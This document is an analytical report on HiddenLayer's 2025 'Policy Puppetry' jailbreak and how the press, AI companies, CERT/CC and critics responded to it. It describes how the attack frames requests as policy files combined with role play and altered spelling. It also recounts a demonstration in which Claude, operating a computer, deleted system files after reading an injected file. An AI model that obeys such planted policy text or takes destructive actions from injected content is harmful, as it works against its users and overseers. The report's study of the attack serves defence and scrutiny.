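# Media and AI company responses to HiddenLayer's "Policy Puppetry" jailbreak

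## The April 2025 announcement and how the press reported it

Policy Puppetry is a technique for getting AI chatbots to write things their makers trained them to refuse. HiddenLayer, a company in Austin, Texas, that sells security software for AI systems, announced it on 24 April 2025. Its researchers Conor McCauley, Kenneth Yeung, Jason Martin and Kasimir Schulz reported that a single prompt, slightly altered for a few models, got past the safeguards of chatbots from eight developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Technology and security news sites covered the claim within days, several with headlines about "all" or "every" major AI model.

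According to HiddenLayer, the company grew out of a 2019 attack that exploited the AI model in Cylance's antivirus product. Chris Sestito, now HiddenLayer's chief executive, led threat research at Cylance. The four researchers belong to a HiddenLayer team that finds weaknesses in AI systems and develops defences, according to the company's *Advancing the Science of AI Security*. HiddenLayer's main product, the AISec Platform, monitors customers' AI systems for hostile input and suspicious behaviour. On 22 April, two days before the Policy Puppetry announcement and just ahead of the RSAC security conference, HiddenLayer (2025) released version 2.0, with updated dashboards that show prompt injection attempts. The press release also lists among HiddenLayer's investors M12, the venture fund of Microsoft, whose Copilot is one of the chatbots that HiddenLayer said it had jailbroken.

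### Basic terms

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn to produce text by training on huge quantities of it. Some of that text deals with dangerous subjects. Developers therefore give a model safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests, before they release it to the public, as Princeton University's *Why it’s so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* explains. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare the model's answers and further training favours the kind they preferred.

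A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what it was trained to refuse. Many jailbreaks rely on role play. IBM's *AI jailbreak* explains that the user assigns the model a character, and the model then treats an answer it would normally withhold as appropriate for that character.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions in place of those of the developer or user. A business that builds a product on a language model usually writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Prompt injection is possible because the system prompt and the user's input reach the model as one text, with no inherent separation between them, as Jordan Zebor of the security company F5 explained in a weekly news roundup (Zebor (2025), in *Policy Puppetry, Jumping the Line, and Camels*). One response from developers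 is the instruction hierarchy, training that teaches a model to rank the developer's instructions above the user's. But because the model learns this ranking from training, text that passes convincingly for the developer's can in principle still get the higher rank.

HiddenLayer called Policy Puppetry a prompt injection technique, and most outlets repeated the label. Most of the attention went to the harmful answers, for which "jailbreak" fits better because the person typing the prompt also wants the answer. HiddenLayer also claimed that the technique could make a chatbot reveal its hidden system prompt, which is closer to prompt injection.

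A jailbreak is universal if it works for many different harmful requests, and transferable if it works on models from different companies. HiddenLayer claimed both properties but often used "universal" to mean either one. Each property needs its own evidence. Getting eight companies' models to answer one forbidden question would not show that a prompt is universal, and getting a single model to answer fifty would not show that it is transferable.

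### What HiddenLayer claimed

The attack formats a request to look like a configuration file, which software reads for its settings, and combines this with role play and, for some requests, altered spelling. According to HiddenLayer, the model interprets the text as policy that overrides both the system prompt and its safety training.

HiddenLayer said that the answers it obtained covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, mass violence and self-harm, as well as the contents of system prompts. The fullest list of models in the company's non-technical material comes from Kristin Sestito (2025), in *Universal Bypass Discovery*, a summary on HiddenLayer's website:

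- Anthropic: Claude 3.5 and 3.7
- DeepSeek: R1 and V3
- Google: Gemini 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5
- Meta: the Llama 3 and Llama 4 families
- Microsoft: Copilot
- Mistral: Mixtral 8x22B
- OpenAI: GPT-4o, its smaller version GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-4.1, which was then brand new
- Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba: Qwen 2.5 72B

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is not on it.

The standard version of the prompt did not work on some models, mostly reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. CPO Magazine's *HiddenLayer Prompt Injection Attack Able to Break the Guardrails* named Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, and reported that a minor change to one part of the prompt was enough to get through. This qualifies the idea that a single prompt works on every model. Kristin Sestito described a "point-and-shoot approach" that works even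 when the attacker does not know which model is answering, but an attacker who must adjust the prompt for a given model needs to know or guess which one it is.

By HiddenLayer's account, the discovery was partly luck. In Forbes' *One Prompt Can Bypass Every Major LLM’s Safeguards* (2025), McCauley said the team first found a bypass that seemed very effective against GPT-4o, then learned "to our surprise" that the same prompt worked on practically all the others. The company also said that no earlier technique had beaten the safeguards of almost all leading models since developers introduced the instruction hierarchy.

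HiddenLayer's wording varied on how many models were affected, the point that mattered most to headline writers. Its technical write-up, as the press quoted it, refers to both "all major frontier AI models" and "almost all frontier AI models". It also claims that anyone with a keyboard could now have "complete control over any model". That greatly overstates what a jailbreak does, which is to change the answers in the attacker's own conversation while leaving the model unchanged for everyone else.

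### How four outlets covered it

Forbes published an article on the day of the announcement. The same text is on TechSpective, a technology site, and HiddenLayer reposted it in its newsroom. The article quotes four people, all from HiddenLayer: McCauley, Martin, Chris Sestito and Malcolm Harkins, the chief trust and security officer. It includes no comment from an AI company or outside expert, and no sign that the writer tried the prompt. It is more open than most coverage about HiddenLayer's commercial interest, since it presents external monitoring as the answer and gives the company's "own AISec and AIDR solutions" as examples.

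Some of those quotations look like prepared text. Harkins's remarks on the dangers in healthcare and most of Martin's comment that the flaw lies deep in the training data reappear, unattributed and almost word for word, in Kristin Sestito's summary of 29 April. The article also covers finance, manufacturing and aviation in the same order as the summary. HiddenLayer may have reused its staff's quotes afterwards, or Forbes may have worked from material the company supplied. Either way, the article adds little to what HiddenLayer said except the conclusion that "the age of secure-by-alignment AI may be over", which goes well beyond a finding about one prompt.

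Ionut Arghire's report for SecurityWeek followed on 25 April. *All Major Gen-AI Models Vulnerable to ‘Policy Puppetry’ Prompt Injection Attack* quotes only HiddenLayer's write-up, and it too lacks a test, a company response and an outside opinion. Arghire was careful to note that the attack needed minor adjustments for some models and that earlier research had already shown jailbreaking to be possible. He cited the Context Compliance Attack, which plants a false reply in the conversation history. He was less careful with HiddenLayer's conclusions, stating without attribution that AI models "cannot truly monitor themselves for dangerous content" and need additional security tools. This is HiddenLayer's argument in nearly its own words. The article calls HiddenLayer an "AI security firm" but doesn't mention that it sells such tools.

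Victor Tangermann's *Researchers Find Easy Way to Jailbreak Every Major AI*, published by the popular science and technology site Futurism, draws on the same write-up and on sample answers that HiddenLayer obtained from GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. The samples are the closest any of these articles comes to evidence, because they show a model complying. However, HiddenLayer chose them, and Tangermann did not report trying to reproduce them or asking OpenAI or Anthropic about them. The headline refers to "every" major AI, but the first paragraph narrows this to "nearly every." The article omits the adjustments that some models required, and it repeats the call for "additional security tools" without mentioning that HiddenLayer sells such tools.

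The Hacker News' *New Reports Uncover Jailbreaks, Unsafe Code, and Data Theft Risks* (2025), published on 29 April, gave the attack far less space. The article opens with two other jailbreaks, described in a notice from the CERT Coordination Center, which publishes advisories on security flaws. Policy Puppetry comes later, as one of three further attacks to which leading AI systems "have been found susceptible". The Hacker News did not name HiddenLayer in the text, quote anyone on this attack or mention a remedy for sale. Readers learn that this was one of half a dozen such findings in a few months, but the article states as fact what HiddenLayer had claimed five days earlier about its own experiments.

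### Further coverage

Other outlets repeated the pattern. Michael Vizard's article *HiddenLayer Researchers Surface Prompt Technique Bypassing All AI Guardrails* was on the trade site Security Boulevard by 26 April. His only source was Chris Sestito, but he stated more clearly than anyone else that the disclosure coincided with an update to HiddenLayer's platform, and he spent several paragraphs on the new features. Critics soon faulted the announcement for that commercial link.

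CPO Magazine, which covers data protection, gave more detail than the others but made its own mistakes. It said the compressed prompt was fewer than 200 tokens (the word fragments by which AI developers bill) and concluded that a penny would buy thousands of attacks on GPT-4o. At OpenAI's list price at the time, $2.50 per million input tokens, a penny bought about twenty. The article also refers to policy files that AI models "rely on for their security and safety guidelines", which implies that the attack replaces one such file with another. Refusals come mainly from a model's training, and the model need not have such a file, so the prompt only has to look authoritative. CPO Magazine was more sober than Forbes or Futurism about the danger. It pointed out that fairly simple searches turn up most of what chatbots refuse to explain, and that the danger would be greater once companies let AI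 systems act on their behalf.

The claim continued to spread after that. Zebor repeated it to F5's readers on 28 April without testing it. Daily Security Review's *Major AI Vulnerability Exposed* presented it as an established flaw that gives an attacker "full control". Martin discussed the technique on a data science podcast, in Lorica's *Beyond Guardrails*.

Futurism mentioned HiddenLayer's result again as background in a later article, Landymore's *It's Still Ludicrously Easy to Jailbreak the Strongest AI Models*, and again treated it as established. The article's main story, about a different jailbreak tested by computer scientists at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, was better sourced. It gave readers some idea of how developers had reacted and included an independent view, both of which the Policy Puppetry articles lacked. The Ben-Gurion researchers said that they had warned the developers,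 that some never replied, and that others ruled jailbreaks outside their bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Peter Garraghan of Lancaster University, an academic who had no part in the research, also commented. Much of this came from The Guardian, and the account of the companies' replies came from the researchers alone.

The table compares the six main articles on the points where they differ. None of them describes a test of the jailbreak by the outlet, includes a response about Policy Puppetry from an AI company or outside expert, or mentions a request for one.

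| Article | Date (2025) | Source of its quotations on the attack | Notes that some models needed adjustments | Mentions that HiddenLayer sells a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbes | 24 April | Four HiddenLayer staff | Yes | Yes, by product name |
| SecurityWeek | 25 April | HiddenLayer's write-up | Yes | No |
| Vizard, Security Boulevard | By 26 April | None direct; paraphrases HiddenLayer's chief executive | No | Yes, at length |
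| The Hacker News | 29 April | None | No | No |
| Tangermann, Futurism | Undated | HiddenLayer's write-up and sample answers | No | No |
| CPO Magazine | Undated | No named person; paraphrases the researchers | Yes, and names them | No |

The articles are good evidence of what HiddenLayer claimed and how far the claim spread in its first days. But everything they report about the attack's performance comes from the company, so they amount to one source on whether it worked. The usual measure of performance is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack draws a harmful answer, as scored by a stated judge. No article gives this rate or reports how many requests HiddenLayer tried on each model, how often it repeated them, or who decided that an answer was harmful and accurate enough to count. HiddenLayer's samples show that GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 each complied at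 least once, but a model that complied once in fifty attempts could have produced the same samples as one that complied every time.

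## What the AI companies said and which fixes were proposed

No public statement from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, DeepSeek or Mistral that mentions Policy Puppetry by name has been found, and the press articles contained no company comment. The companies may still have made changes, because a developer can retrain a hosted model or adjust the filters around it without telling anyone. One user in *The Policy Puppetry Prompt*, a thread on the forum Hacker News, could not get the prompt to work and suspected that it was "already patched", but outsiders have no date, model version or description of a fix to check.

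It is also unclear whether HiddenLayer warned the AI companies before publishing. Security researchers often report a flaw privately first so that the maker has time to fix it. HiddenLayer's announcement included the full prompt but did not mention any such contact, and neither did Sestito in the company's summary five days later. If HiddenLayer did warn the AI companies, their silence looks deliberate. Otherwise, they may have learned of the attack when the public did, and their silence in the first few days, when much of the coverage appeared, means little.

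*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) cites earlier studies in which people who reported security flaws complained of delays, disputes over severity and limited feedback. Some academic researchers had also met with hostility.

### CERT/CC's record of two similar jailbreaks

The nearest official record is *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), Vulnerability Note VU#667211 from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), published the day after HiddenLayer's announcement. It covers two other jailbreaks and does not mention Policy Puppetry. David Kuzsmar reported one that relies on imagined scenarios, and Jacob Liddle reported one that asks the model how it should not reply. The note lists chatbots from seven of the eight developers whose models HiddenLayer said its prompt worked on (all but Alibaba), plus Grok, although Liddle's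 jailbreak did not extend to Meta's. CERT/CC considered both jailbreaks to be of low severity on their own, but thought the risk was greater because almost the same wording worked on so many systems.

CERT/CC notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 6 March 2025, seven weeks before publishing its note. It notified Meta on 18 March and X, which it lists as the company behind Grok, on 8 April. CERT/CC lists the status of six of these seven companies as "Unknown" and reports receiving no statement from them. Microsoft has no entry, although its Copilot is listed as an affected service, so the note doesn't show whether anyone contacted the company.

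Only DeepSeek has a statement on record, dated 27 March. It called the report "a traditional jailbreak attack" and denied that it revealed a flaw in the system's architecture. It also said that the "system prompt" and "internal parameters" in the example were hallucinations, made up by the model. CERT/CC then recorded DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by the first jailbreak. That status is odd, because the same note lists DeepSeek among the affected services and DeepSeek accepted in its reply that a jailbreak took place.

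DeepSeek's point about hallucination applies to HiddenLayer's claims too. A chatbot that recites its "system prompt" may be inventing a plausible one, and only a comparison with the real text can show whether it is. Anthropic publishes its system prompts, which makes the comparison possible for Claude. It also doesn't regard their exposure as a security problem, and wrote in a 2026 post on its safeguards that it does not intend to prevent people from getting Claude to reveal them. The post does not mention HiddenLayer, but it conflicts with HiddenLayer's announcement, which lists the exposure of system prompts as one of four kinds of harm.

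The note's account of fixes is harder to interpret. Under "Solution", its author, Christopher Cullen, wrote that various affected vendors "have provided statements on the issue" and had changed their services to prevent the jailbreak. Yet the vendor entries contain only one statement, in which DeepSeek promises only to keep improving its model's security. Some companies may have replied in confidence, or the "Solution" paragraph may be wrong. The note doesn't name a company that made a change or describe what it changed, so readers can't safely conclude either that the industry fixed the problem or that six companies ignored it. CERT/CC had contacted the companies itself, with the sponsorship of CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, whereas there is no record of who was notified about Policy Puppetry.

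### The dispute over repair

Over two weeks, HiddenLayer became more pessimistic about whether the flaw could be fixed. On 24 April it called the attack "difficult to patch", saying it exploits how models learn from policy documents in their training data. On 8 May, Schulz and Harkins presented the work in a webinar, where the message was that "this can't be patched", according to an attendee's notes (sushantvema, 2025).

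A company can retrain a model it hosts, but HiddenLayer said that this takes months, changes the behaviour of products that customers have built on the model, and would probably be followed by a new attack as soon as the update came out. Sestito added that training a model to resist one trick can make it vulnerable to another and worse at legitimate tasks. Sestito also said that removing the relevant text from the training data had proved infeasible for other kinds of unwanted content. Open-weight models are harder to fix because anyone can download and run their files, so a developer can release a safer version but cannot recall the copies that people already have.

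The point about open-weight models is sound regardless of who makes it. The claim about hosted models is weaker than the slogan suggests because, according to sushantvema's notes, HiddenLayer also conceded that providers could block specific attacks before they reach the model. HiddenLayer's actual argument was that nobody can remove the underlying weakness quickly, which is plausible but also true of jailbreaks in general.

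HiddenLayer proposed a separate detector that examines text going into and out of the model and, in an AI agent, text passing between the model and its tools. The presenters said the detector should recognise the idea of a false policy, because a program that looks for the exact wording of the published template would miss variations. They gave HiddenLayer's AISec Platform as an example and, with a "maybe", Llama Guard, a safety filter from Meta. The announcement includes a picture of AISec detecting the attack, but no figures for how many variations it catches or how often it flags harmless text. A buyer would need those figures, because programmers often paste configuration files into chatbots.

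Asked whether attackers were already using the technique, Harkins said he believed they were, but that organisations lacked the tools to see it. By that reasoning, the lack of known attacks is a reason to buy detection software, but it is not evidence that attacks were taking place.

### Layers of protection

AI companies generally respond to jailbreaks by saying that a model's refusals are only one of several defences. "Bypassing one doesn't bypass the others," Anthropic spokesperson Paruul Maheshwary said in a May 2026 New York Times article about jailbreaks, which The Star also ran as *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026). Maheshwary was not responding to Policy Puppetry. The article's main example was an Italian study in which requests written in verse got past the safeguards of 31 AI systems.

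Anthropic lists its layers of defense as safety training, classifiers (filters that are themselves AI models), controls on who gets access, and later review of how people have used the model. In a separate post, Anthropic explained that the filters work in two stages. A program that needs little computing power first checks every exchange by reading the model's internal activity. If an exchange looks suspicious, a more powerful classifier examines both the user's messages and the model's answers. A prompt that gets the model to comply by assigning it a role therefore still has to get past filters that the role doesn't apply to.

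How much layered defenses help depends on whether the layers fail independently. If two layers each stop 90% of attacks, 1% of attacks get through both when their failures are unrelated, but 10% do when the same attacks get past both. HiddenLayer argued in its webinar, also without giving figures, that the altered spelling in its prompt could help defeat filters as well as the model's training, which would make the layers less independent than Maheshwary's comment implies.

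The Star also reported that companies sometimes leave a loophole open because closing it would block legitimate work. The security firm LayerX had told Anthropic that Claude would attack a computer network if the user claimed to be testing its defences, and the loophole was still there weeks later. Closing it might have stopped criminals, but it might also have stopped the professionals whom companies hire to run such tests. The provider's outer layers also don't protect an open-weight model that someone runs on their own computer, so a business that builds on one has to supply its own filter.

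HiddenLayer and the AI companies both rely on programs outside the model to catch what its training misses, so they disagree less than the announcement suggests. They differ mainly over whether customers can trust the developer's own filters or should buy filters from another company.

### A proposal to separate trusted from untrusted text

A more ambitious idea is to change the model so that a user's text cannot pass for the developer's. Goertzel and Yibelo (2025), in *PICO*, a paper dated a week after HiddenLayer's announcement, proposed a design with two input channels. One part of the model processes the system prompt and stays frozen, so that later training can't alter it. Another part processes the user's text. A gate then mixes the two results:

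$$F(S,U) = \alpha\,E_S(S) + (1-\alpha)\,E_U(U)$$

Here $S$ is the system prompt, $U$ is the user's text, and $E_S$ and $E_U$ convert each into the numbers the model works with. The gate, $\alpha$, lies between 0 and 1, and at 1 the model attends only to the system prompt. The gate is set to the highest of a basic setting, a score from a component trained to spot attacks, and a score from a database of known security threats.

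Goertzel and Yibelo prove that the mixture stays close to the trusted instructions if the gate is high enough. The mixture differs from $E_S(S)$ by $(1-\alpha)$ times the gap between the two channels, so a gate of 0.95 leaves at most 5% of that gap. But they assume that the gate rises for every attack, and their second result, which protects ordinary users, relies on the gate staying low for harmless text. Both results therefore depend on a detector that can tell a malicious policy file from an innocent one, which is the problem the design was supposed to solve. Goertzel and Yibelo acknowledge that their formal results hold only under such conditions.

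The PICO paper does not test its design, leaving experiments to future work. Its section on Policy Puppetry works through a hypothetical example, using its own simplified policy block instead of HiddenLayer's prompt, and argues that PICO "likely" works better than other defences. Building the full version would require training a new model from scratch, though the paper sketches a cheaper way to adapt an existing one.

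Later research supports their diagnosis, but not their remedy. Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied how models distinguish their own privileged text from a user's (summarised in Willison, 2026). They found that models rely more on a passage's style than on the markers that show its source. In one set of attacks, the user's message imitated the model's private reasoning. When the researchers reworded the imitation to remove that style, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

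### The suspension of two Claude models in June 2026

In April 2025 a company could leave a jailbreak claim unanswered with few visible consequences. Less than fourteen months later, a much narrower claim led to Anthropic taking two of its models offline worldwide. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected cybersecurity partners. On 12 June the US government ordered it to bar all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not immediately verify its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

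Anthropic replied publicly the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), describing the finding as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" that essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It said that other public models could find the same flaws, and that new releases would halt across the industry if withdrawing a model on such grounds became the general standard. Willison noted that Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, also read the report behind the order and judged that the model was "working as intended". Anthropic had given her the report, but she said it was not paying her.

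The government let some approved organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. Fortune (2026) quoted Benno Kass, a Commerce Department spokesman, as saying that officials had worked to keep America's lead in AI "while safeguarding our security". The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after the models had gone offline, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

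By then Anthropic had a fix as well as a rebuttal. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) revealed that the report came from researchers at Amazon and announced a new classifier that blocked their technique in over 99% of cases but caused more false alarms in ordinary coding. Anthropic had trained the classifier in under three weeks, which was possible because it was repairing a filter rather than retraining the model.

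Anthropic also began drafting a common severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft rates a jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A technique that is already public, as HiddenLayer's template was from the first day, gets the full score for being easy to find. The scale is limited to cyberattacks, so it would not cover the answers about biological and nuclear weapons that HiddenLayer's announcement focused on.

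## Whether the attack was new: the critics and HiddenLayer's replies

People disagreed from the start about how much Policy Puppetry added to what attackers could already do. Much of the public argument took place on Hacker News, a forum for programmers unrelated to the news site The Hacker News. In its thread *The Policy Puppetry Prompt*, users complained that the trick was old, that jailbreaks hardly mattered, and that HiddenLayer was advertising. These complaints are separate, since HiddenLayer could be advertising an old trick and still be accurately describing a real danger. Most of the commenters are anonymous, so their arguments can be judged only on their content.

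### The charge that it was an old trick

A user called hugmynutus described the attack as "just a variant of the classic" prompt that asks a model to pretend to be someone else. Hugmynutus wrote that such prompts had been around for more than four years and still worked to some extent, but that "modern skeleton key attacks are far more effective". The four-year figure is doubtful, because ChatGPT was less than two and a half years old in April 2025, and although people had given personas to earlier language models, those models had little safety training to defeat.

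The point about role play is right, though. By the end of 2022, ChatGPT users were sharing a prompt that told it to play a character called DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", who had no restrictions. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), a study of jailbreak prompts, counts this prompt among the best known. *MasterKey* (2023) describes jailbreak prompts as templates that hide a harmful question, for instance inside a simulated experiment, and let the user swap in a different question. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) lists role play among the most used approaches and matches it to categories in several earlier classifications, one from 2023.

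HiddenLayer did not claim to have invented role play. Its technical post announcing the attack, *Novel Universal Bypass for All Major LLMs* (McCauley, Yeung and colleagues, 2025), calls role play "well-known" and presents it, along with altered spelling, as an addition to the company's own policy technique. Kenneth Yeung knew the field's history, having co-written an overview of jailbreaking and related attacks for HiddenLayer, *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLMs* (2024).

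A developer who experimented with the attack divided it into the structure of the prompt, the role play and the altered spelling, and called it "rather creative and ingenious" (*Policy Puppetry Prompt Injection* (2025)). hugmynutus's description covers only the role play and leaves out the structure, the part HiddenLayer claimed as its own.

### The configuration-file framing

Two classifications distinguish this structure from role play. In an update to its taxonomy of prompt attacks, HiddenLayer lists role-playing, policy puppetry and output encoding as separate techniques. *Deep Dive Into the Latest Jailbreak Techniques We've Seen in the Wild* (Sarig, 2025), a post for the security company Pillar, puts the attack under "Policy Framing Attacks" and dates its discovery to April 2025. Neither is strong evidence of novelty, because HiddenLayer was classifying its own invention and Sarig was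 partly summarising what other companies had disclosed.

MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium that builds AI benchmarks, ran a better test. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) sorts jailbreaks by how they work and separates "Role-Play and Template Jailbreaks" from "Wrappers and Schemas". It tested eight open-weight systems with 264 harmful requests, first directly and then inside jailbreaks. Unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65% across all the attacks, and these two categories had the highest average success rates. MLCommons keeps its prompts secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether Policy Puppetry is among them, but the result supports HiddenLayer's view that structure is an effective attack in its own right.

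It is less clear whether the policy idea deserves its own name. *BELLS-O* (2026), a study of programs that supervise language models, drew partly on HiddenLayer's taxonomy. Its list of 13 techniques has entries for role play, encoding, appeals to authority and "structural obfuscation", but none for policy puppetry.

The closest precedent is the other one hugmynutus mentioned. Microsoft's *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique* describes a multi-step conversation in which the user persuades a model to add to its guidelines. The model then answers every request, adding a warning to harmful material instead of refusing. Sarig defines policy framing as convincing a model that updated or alternate policies permit unsafe answers. Skeleton Key fits that definition, and Microsoft tested it about a year before HiddenLayer's announcement.

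Policy Puppetry shows the model a different set of rules as if they were already in force, rather than asking it to revise its own, and does so in a single message. That is a real change of method, though a smaller one than the word "novel" in HiddenLayer's title suggests. The commenter hugmynutus claimed that Skeleton Key was far more effective but gave no evidence.

The named specialists who wrote about the attack were more generous than the forum commenters. Zebor, the F5 security engineer, called it "novel", and Goertzel and Yibelo called it "sophisticated" and designed a defence with it in mind. As named experts, they carry more weight than a pseudonymous commenter, but Zebor was summarising HiddenLayer's research for a weekly roundup and did not compare the attack with earlier ones. He also remarked that new kinds of prompt injection seemed to turn up every week.

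### One prompt for many models

HiddenLayer emphasized the attack's reach even more. McCauley and colleagues wrote that its "truly unique and groundbreaking feature" was that one prompt worked on almost all models without modification. Their table lists 21 models, 18 marked simply "Yes" and three with "minor adjustments". They wrote that earlier jailbreaks were not universal and were "almost never transferable". The Forbes article, in TechSpective's copy, recast this claim as a contrast with older techniques that "relied on model-specific exploits or brute-force engineering".

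Andy Zou and colleagues had already claimed both properties in the title of a July 2023 paper, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They ran an automated search on open-weight models for strings of characters that made a model comply when added to a harmful request. Some of the strings also worked on commercial chatbots. In June 2026 Willison, a programmer who writes often about prompt injection, was still wondering whether Anthropic had ever successfully dealt with this class of attack.

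HiddenLayer could fairly answer that its prompt is a different kind of attack because a person can write and adapt it by hand. Zou's method needs computing power and access to a model's internals, and its output often looks like gibberish. *BELLS-O* makes a similar distinction, testing only "model-agnostic" jailbreaks and excluding prompts that come from this kind of optimisation because they depend on the model used to find them.

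Skeleton Key is harder to distinguish from Policy Puppetry because it also uses ordinary language. In April and May 2024, Microsoft found that it worked on seven models from six companies: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI. The requests covered explosives, bioweapons, self-harm and other subjects, and Microsoft reported that all the affected models complied fully. Like HiddenLayer, Microsoft gave no success rates. Judging by what Microsoft and HiddenLayer published, though, Skeleton Key was already universal and transferable, although Microsoft showed this on a third as many models as HiddenLayer did.

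HiddenLayer claimed the first universal and transferable technique "post-instruction hierarchy", a qualification that some of the press dropped. OpenAI researchers published the instruction hierarchy, a training method, in April 2024, and OpenAI first announced a model trained with it, GPT-4o-mini, in July. Microsoft's tests were therefore too early to contradict HiddenLayer's claim.

The qualification matters because there was already a sign that such training could help. GPT-4 resisted Skeleton Key when the request came in the user's message and complied only when it came in the system prompt. Microsoft concluded that the model's ability to tell user messages from system prompts was making attacks harder. A prompt that defeated models trained more thoroughly this way would be an advance for attackers.

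HiddenLayer did not show that its prompt was the first to defeat instruction-hierarchy training. McCauley and colleagues report no trials of Skeleton Key or any other older jailbreak on their 21 models, so readers cannot tell whether those jailbreaks had stopped working. They also do not identify which models had that training. Mixtral 8x22B, one of the 21, came out in the same month as OpenAI's paper on the training, so success against it is little evidence that the prompt can defeat the training.

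The two jailbreaks in the CERT Coordination Center's note also cast doubt on the claim that HiddenLayer's attack was the "first", because the centre was already notifying companies about them seven weeks before HiddenLayer's announcement. HiddenLayer's post gives no date for its discovery, so the company may have been the first to publish a jailbreak of this kind, by a day, but not the first to find one.

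### HiddenLayer's replies

HiddenLayer answered some of the criticism in its webinar on 8 May 2025. According to an attendee's notes, the presenters called it a misconception that the attack needs role play. They said they had used role play to speed up the search for a universal jailbreak, but most real uses of the technique could do without it. They added that altered spelling helped the jailbreak transfer to more models but was not essential, and that the text did not need a valid file format as long as the model could interpret it as policy.

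One example in the technical post supports this. HiddenLayer built a healthcare chatbot whose system prompt forbade medical advice, then got a treatment plan from it using policy-style text, without a fictional story or altered spelling. In at least this case, the framing alone overrode a developer's instruction.

But overriding a ban on medical advice is a different task from getting past safety training on nuclear or biological weapons. For that, HiddenLayer's published template combined the framing with role play, and the company recommended altered spelling for the most extreme requests and the more advanced models. It did not publish a test that removed one part at a time, which would have shown how much the new part contributed. The webinar's explanation supports the critics. If role play led the team to the universal jailbreak and altered spelling made it work on more models, familiar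 techniques account for much of the attack's reported success.

The presenters also objected to calling the technique "just a jailbreak". They said the team had first devised it to attack AI agents HiddenLayer had built for itself, including a tax adviser, and that the greater danger was in agents and business applications. In a recorded demonstration, a user asked Claude, which was operating a computer, to summarise a file. The file contained a Policy Puppetry attack, and Claude deleted the computer's system files.

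This is prompt injection in the strict sense, because the user is the victim and never sees the hostile text. The outcome is more serious than a forbidden answer, but this is a single demonstration, and the notes give no success rate. It also partly conflicts with the "point-and-shoot" claim. McCauley and colleagues wrote that policy attacks are extremely effective "when handcrafted to circumvent a specific system prompt", so an attack on a particular business may need tailoring to its application.

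### Whether jailbreaks matter

Another forum user, wavemode, asked whether jailbreaks were "still even news", since there had always been simple ways to get forbidden answers. Wavemode said this was why the main chatbots also had filters to block or rewrite the model's output. Another user, pierrec, replied that HiddenLayer's attack easily got around those too. A long run of jailbreaks makes another one less newsworthy, but it is also a sign that developers had not solved the problem.

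Others questioned whether refusals have anything to do with safety. The user eadmund argued that a model that explains how to make a bomb is no more dangerous than a library book with the same instructions, and that refusals should be called censorship. The user kouteiheika objected to HiddenLayer calling people who jailbreak a chatbot "attackers" and asked whom they were attacking. That question is fair when someone wants an answer for their own use, but not in the case of the file-deletion demonstration.

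The user eximius answered eadmund's argument by saying that a refusal is a low-stakes test of control. If developers cannot stop a model from saying something, eximius argued, people have little reason to trust them to stop it from doing something harmful. Eadmund replied that a model acts only when a person connects it to other systems, and that the person is then at fault. A third user, nemomarx, suggested controlling the model's actions, for example with a list of commands it may send.

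Such a list would work even if the model were completely fooled, so a model's failure to refuse does not prove that an agent is uncontrollable. The list helps less when the agent's job requires dangerous permissions. In HiddenLayer's demonstration, Claude had permission to run commands, and the attack gave it a harmful one. The user swatcoder concluded that software should treat all of a language model's input and output as untrusted. HiddenLayer similarly advised application developers to check every source of text and consider how much damage each tool could do.

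The library-book argument is strongest for information that is easy to find. In *Jailbreaking*, an undated essay for the security company Blue41, Tim Van hamme largely agreed with the argument. He wrote that jailbroken chatbots at the time revealed little that search engines and textbooks did not, and that serious attackers would find it easier to modify an open-weight model. But he expected the risk to grow as models became more capable and took over tasks such as payments and email. On the forum, drdeca argued that refusing to repeat public information may achieve little, but that developers will need to know how to make a model refuse if it can one day plan harmful acts better than people can.

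These arguments concern the attack's importance, not whether it was new. They also count against HiddenLayer's choice of examples more than its overall warning. The library-book objection applies to the weapons instructions that led the announcement, but not to the agents that the webinar emphasized.

### The sales motive

The user layer8 dismissed the announcement as "an advertorial" for HiddenLayer's AISec Platform. Another, jaggederest, compared the company to a window glass firm that pays people to smash windows. The announcement clearly had a commercial purpose. In a summary written five days later, Sestito called HiddenLayer's product "The Defense System AI Has Been Waiting For" and ended by inviting readers to request a demo. Sestito also got the attack's name wrong, calling it "Prompt Puppetry".

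The glass comparison is partly unfair, because HiddenLayer did not create the weakness it reported. It works better as a criticism of how the company disclosed the weakness, since HiddenLayer published a working template on the day of the announcement. Microsoft also promoted several of its own security services in its Skeleton Key post, but it told the affected developers before publishing.

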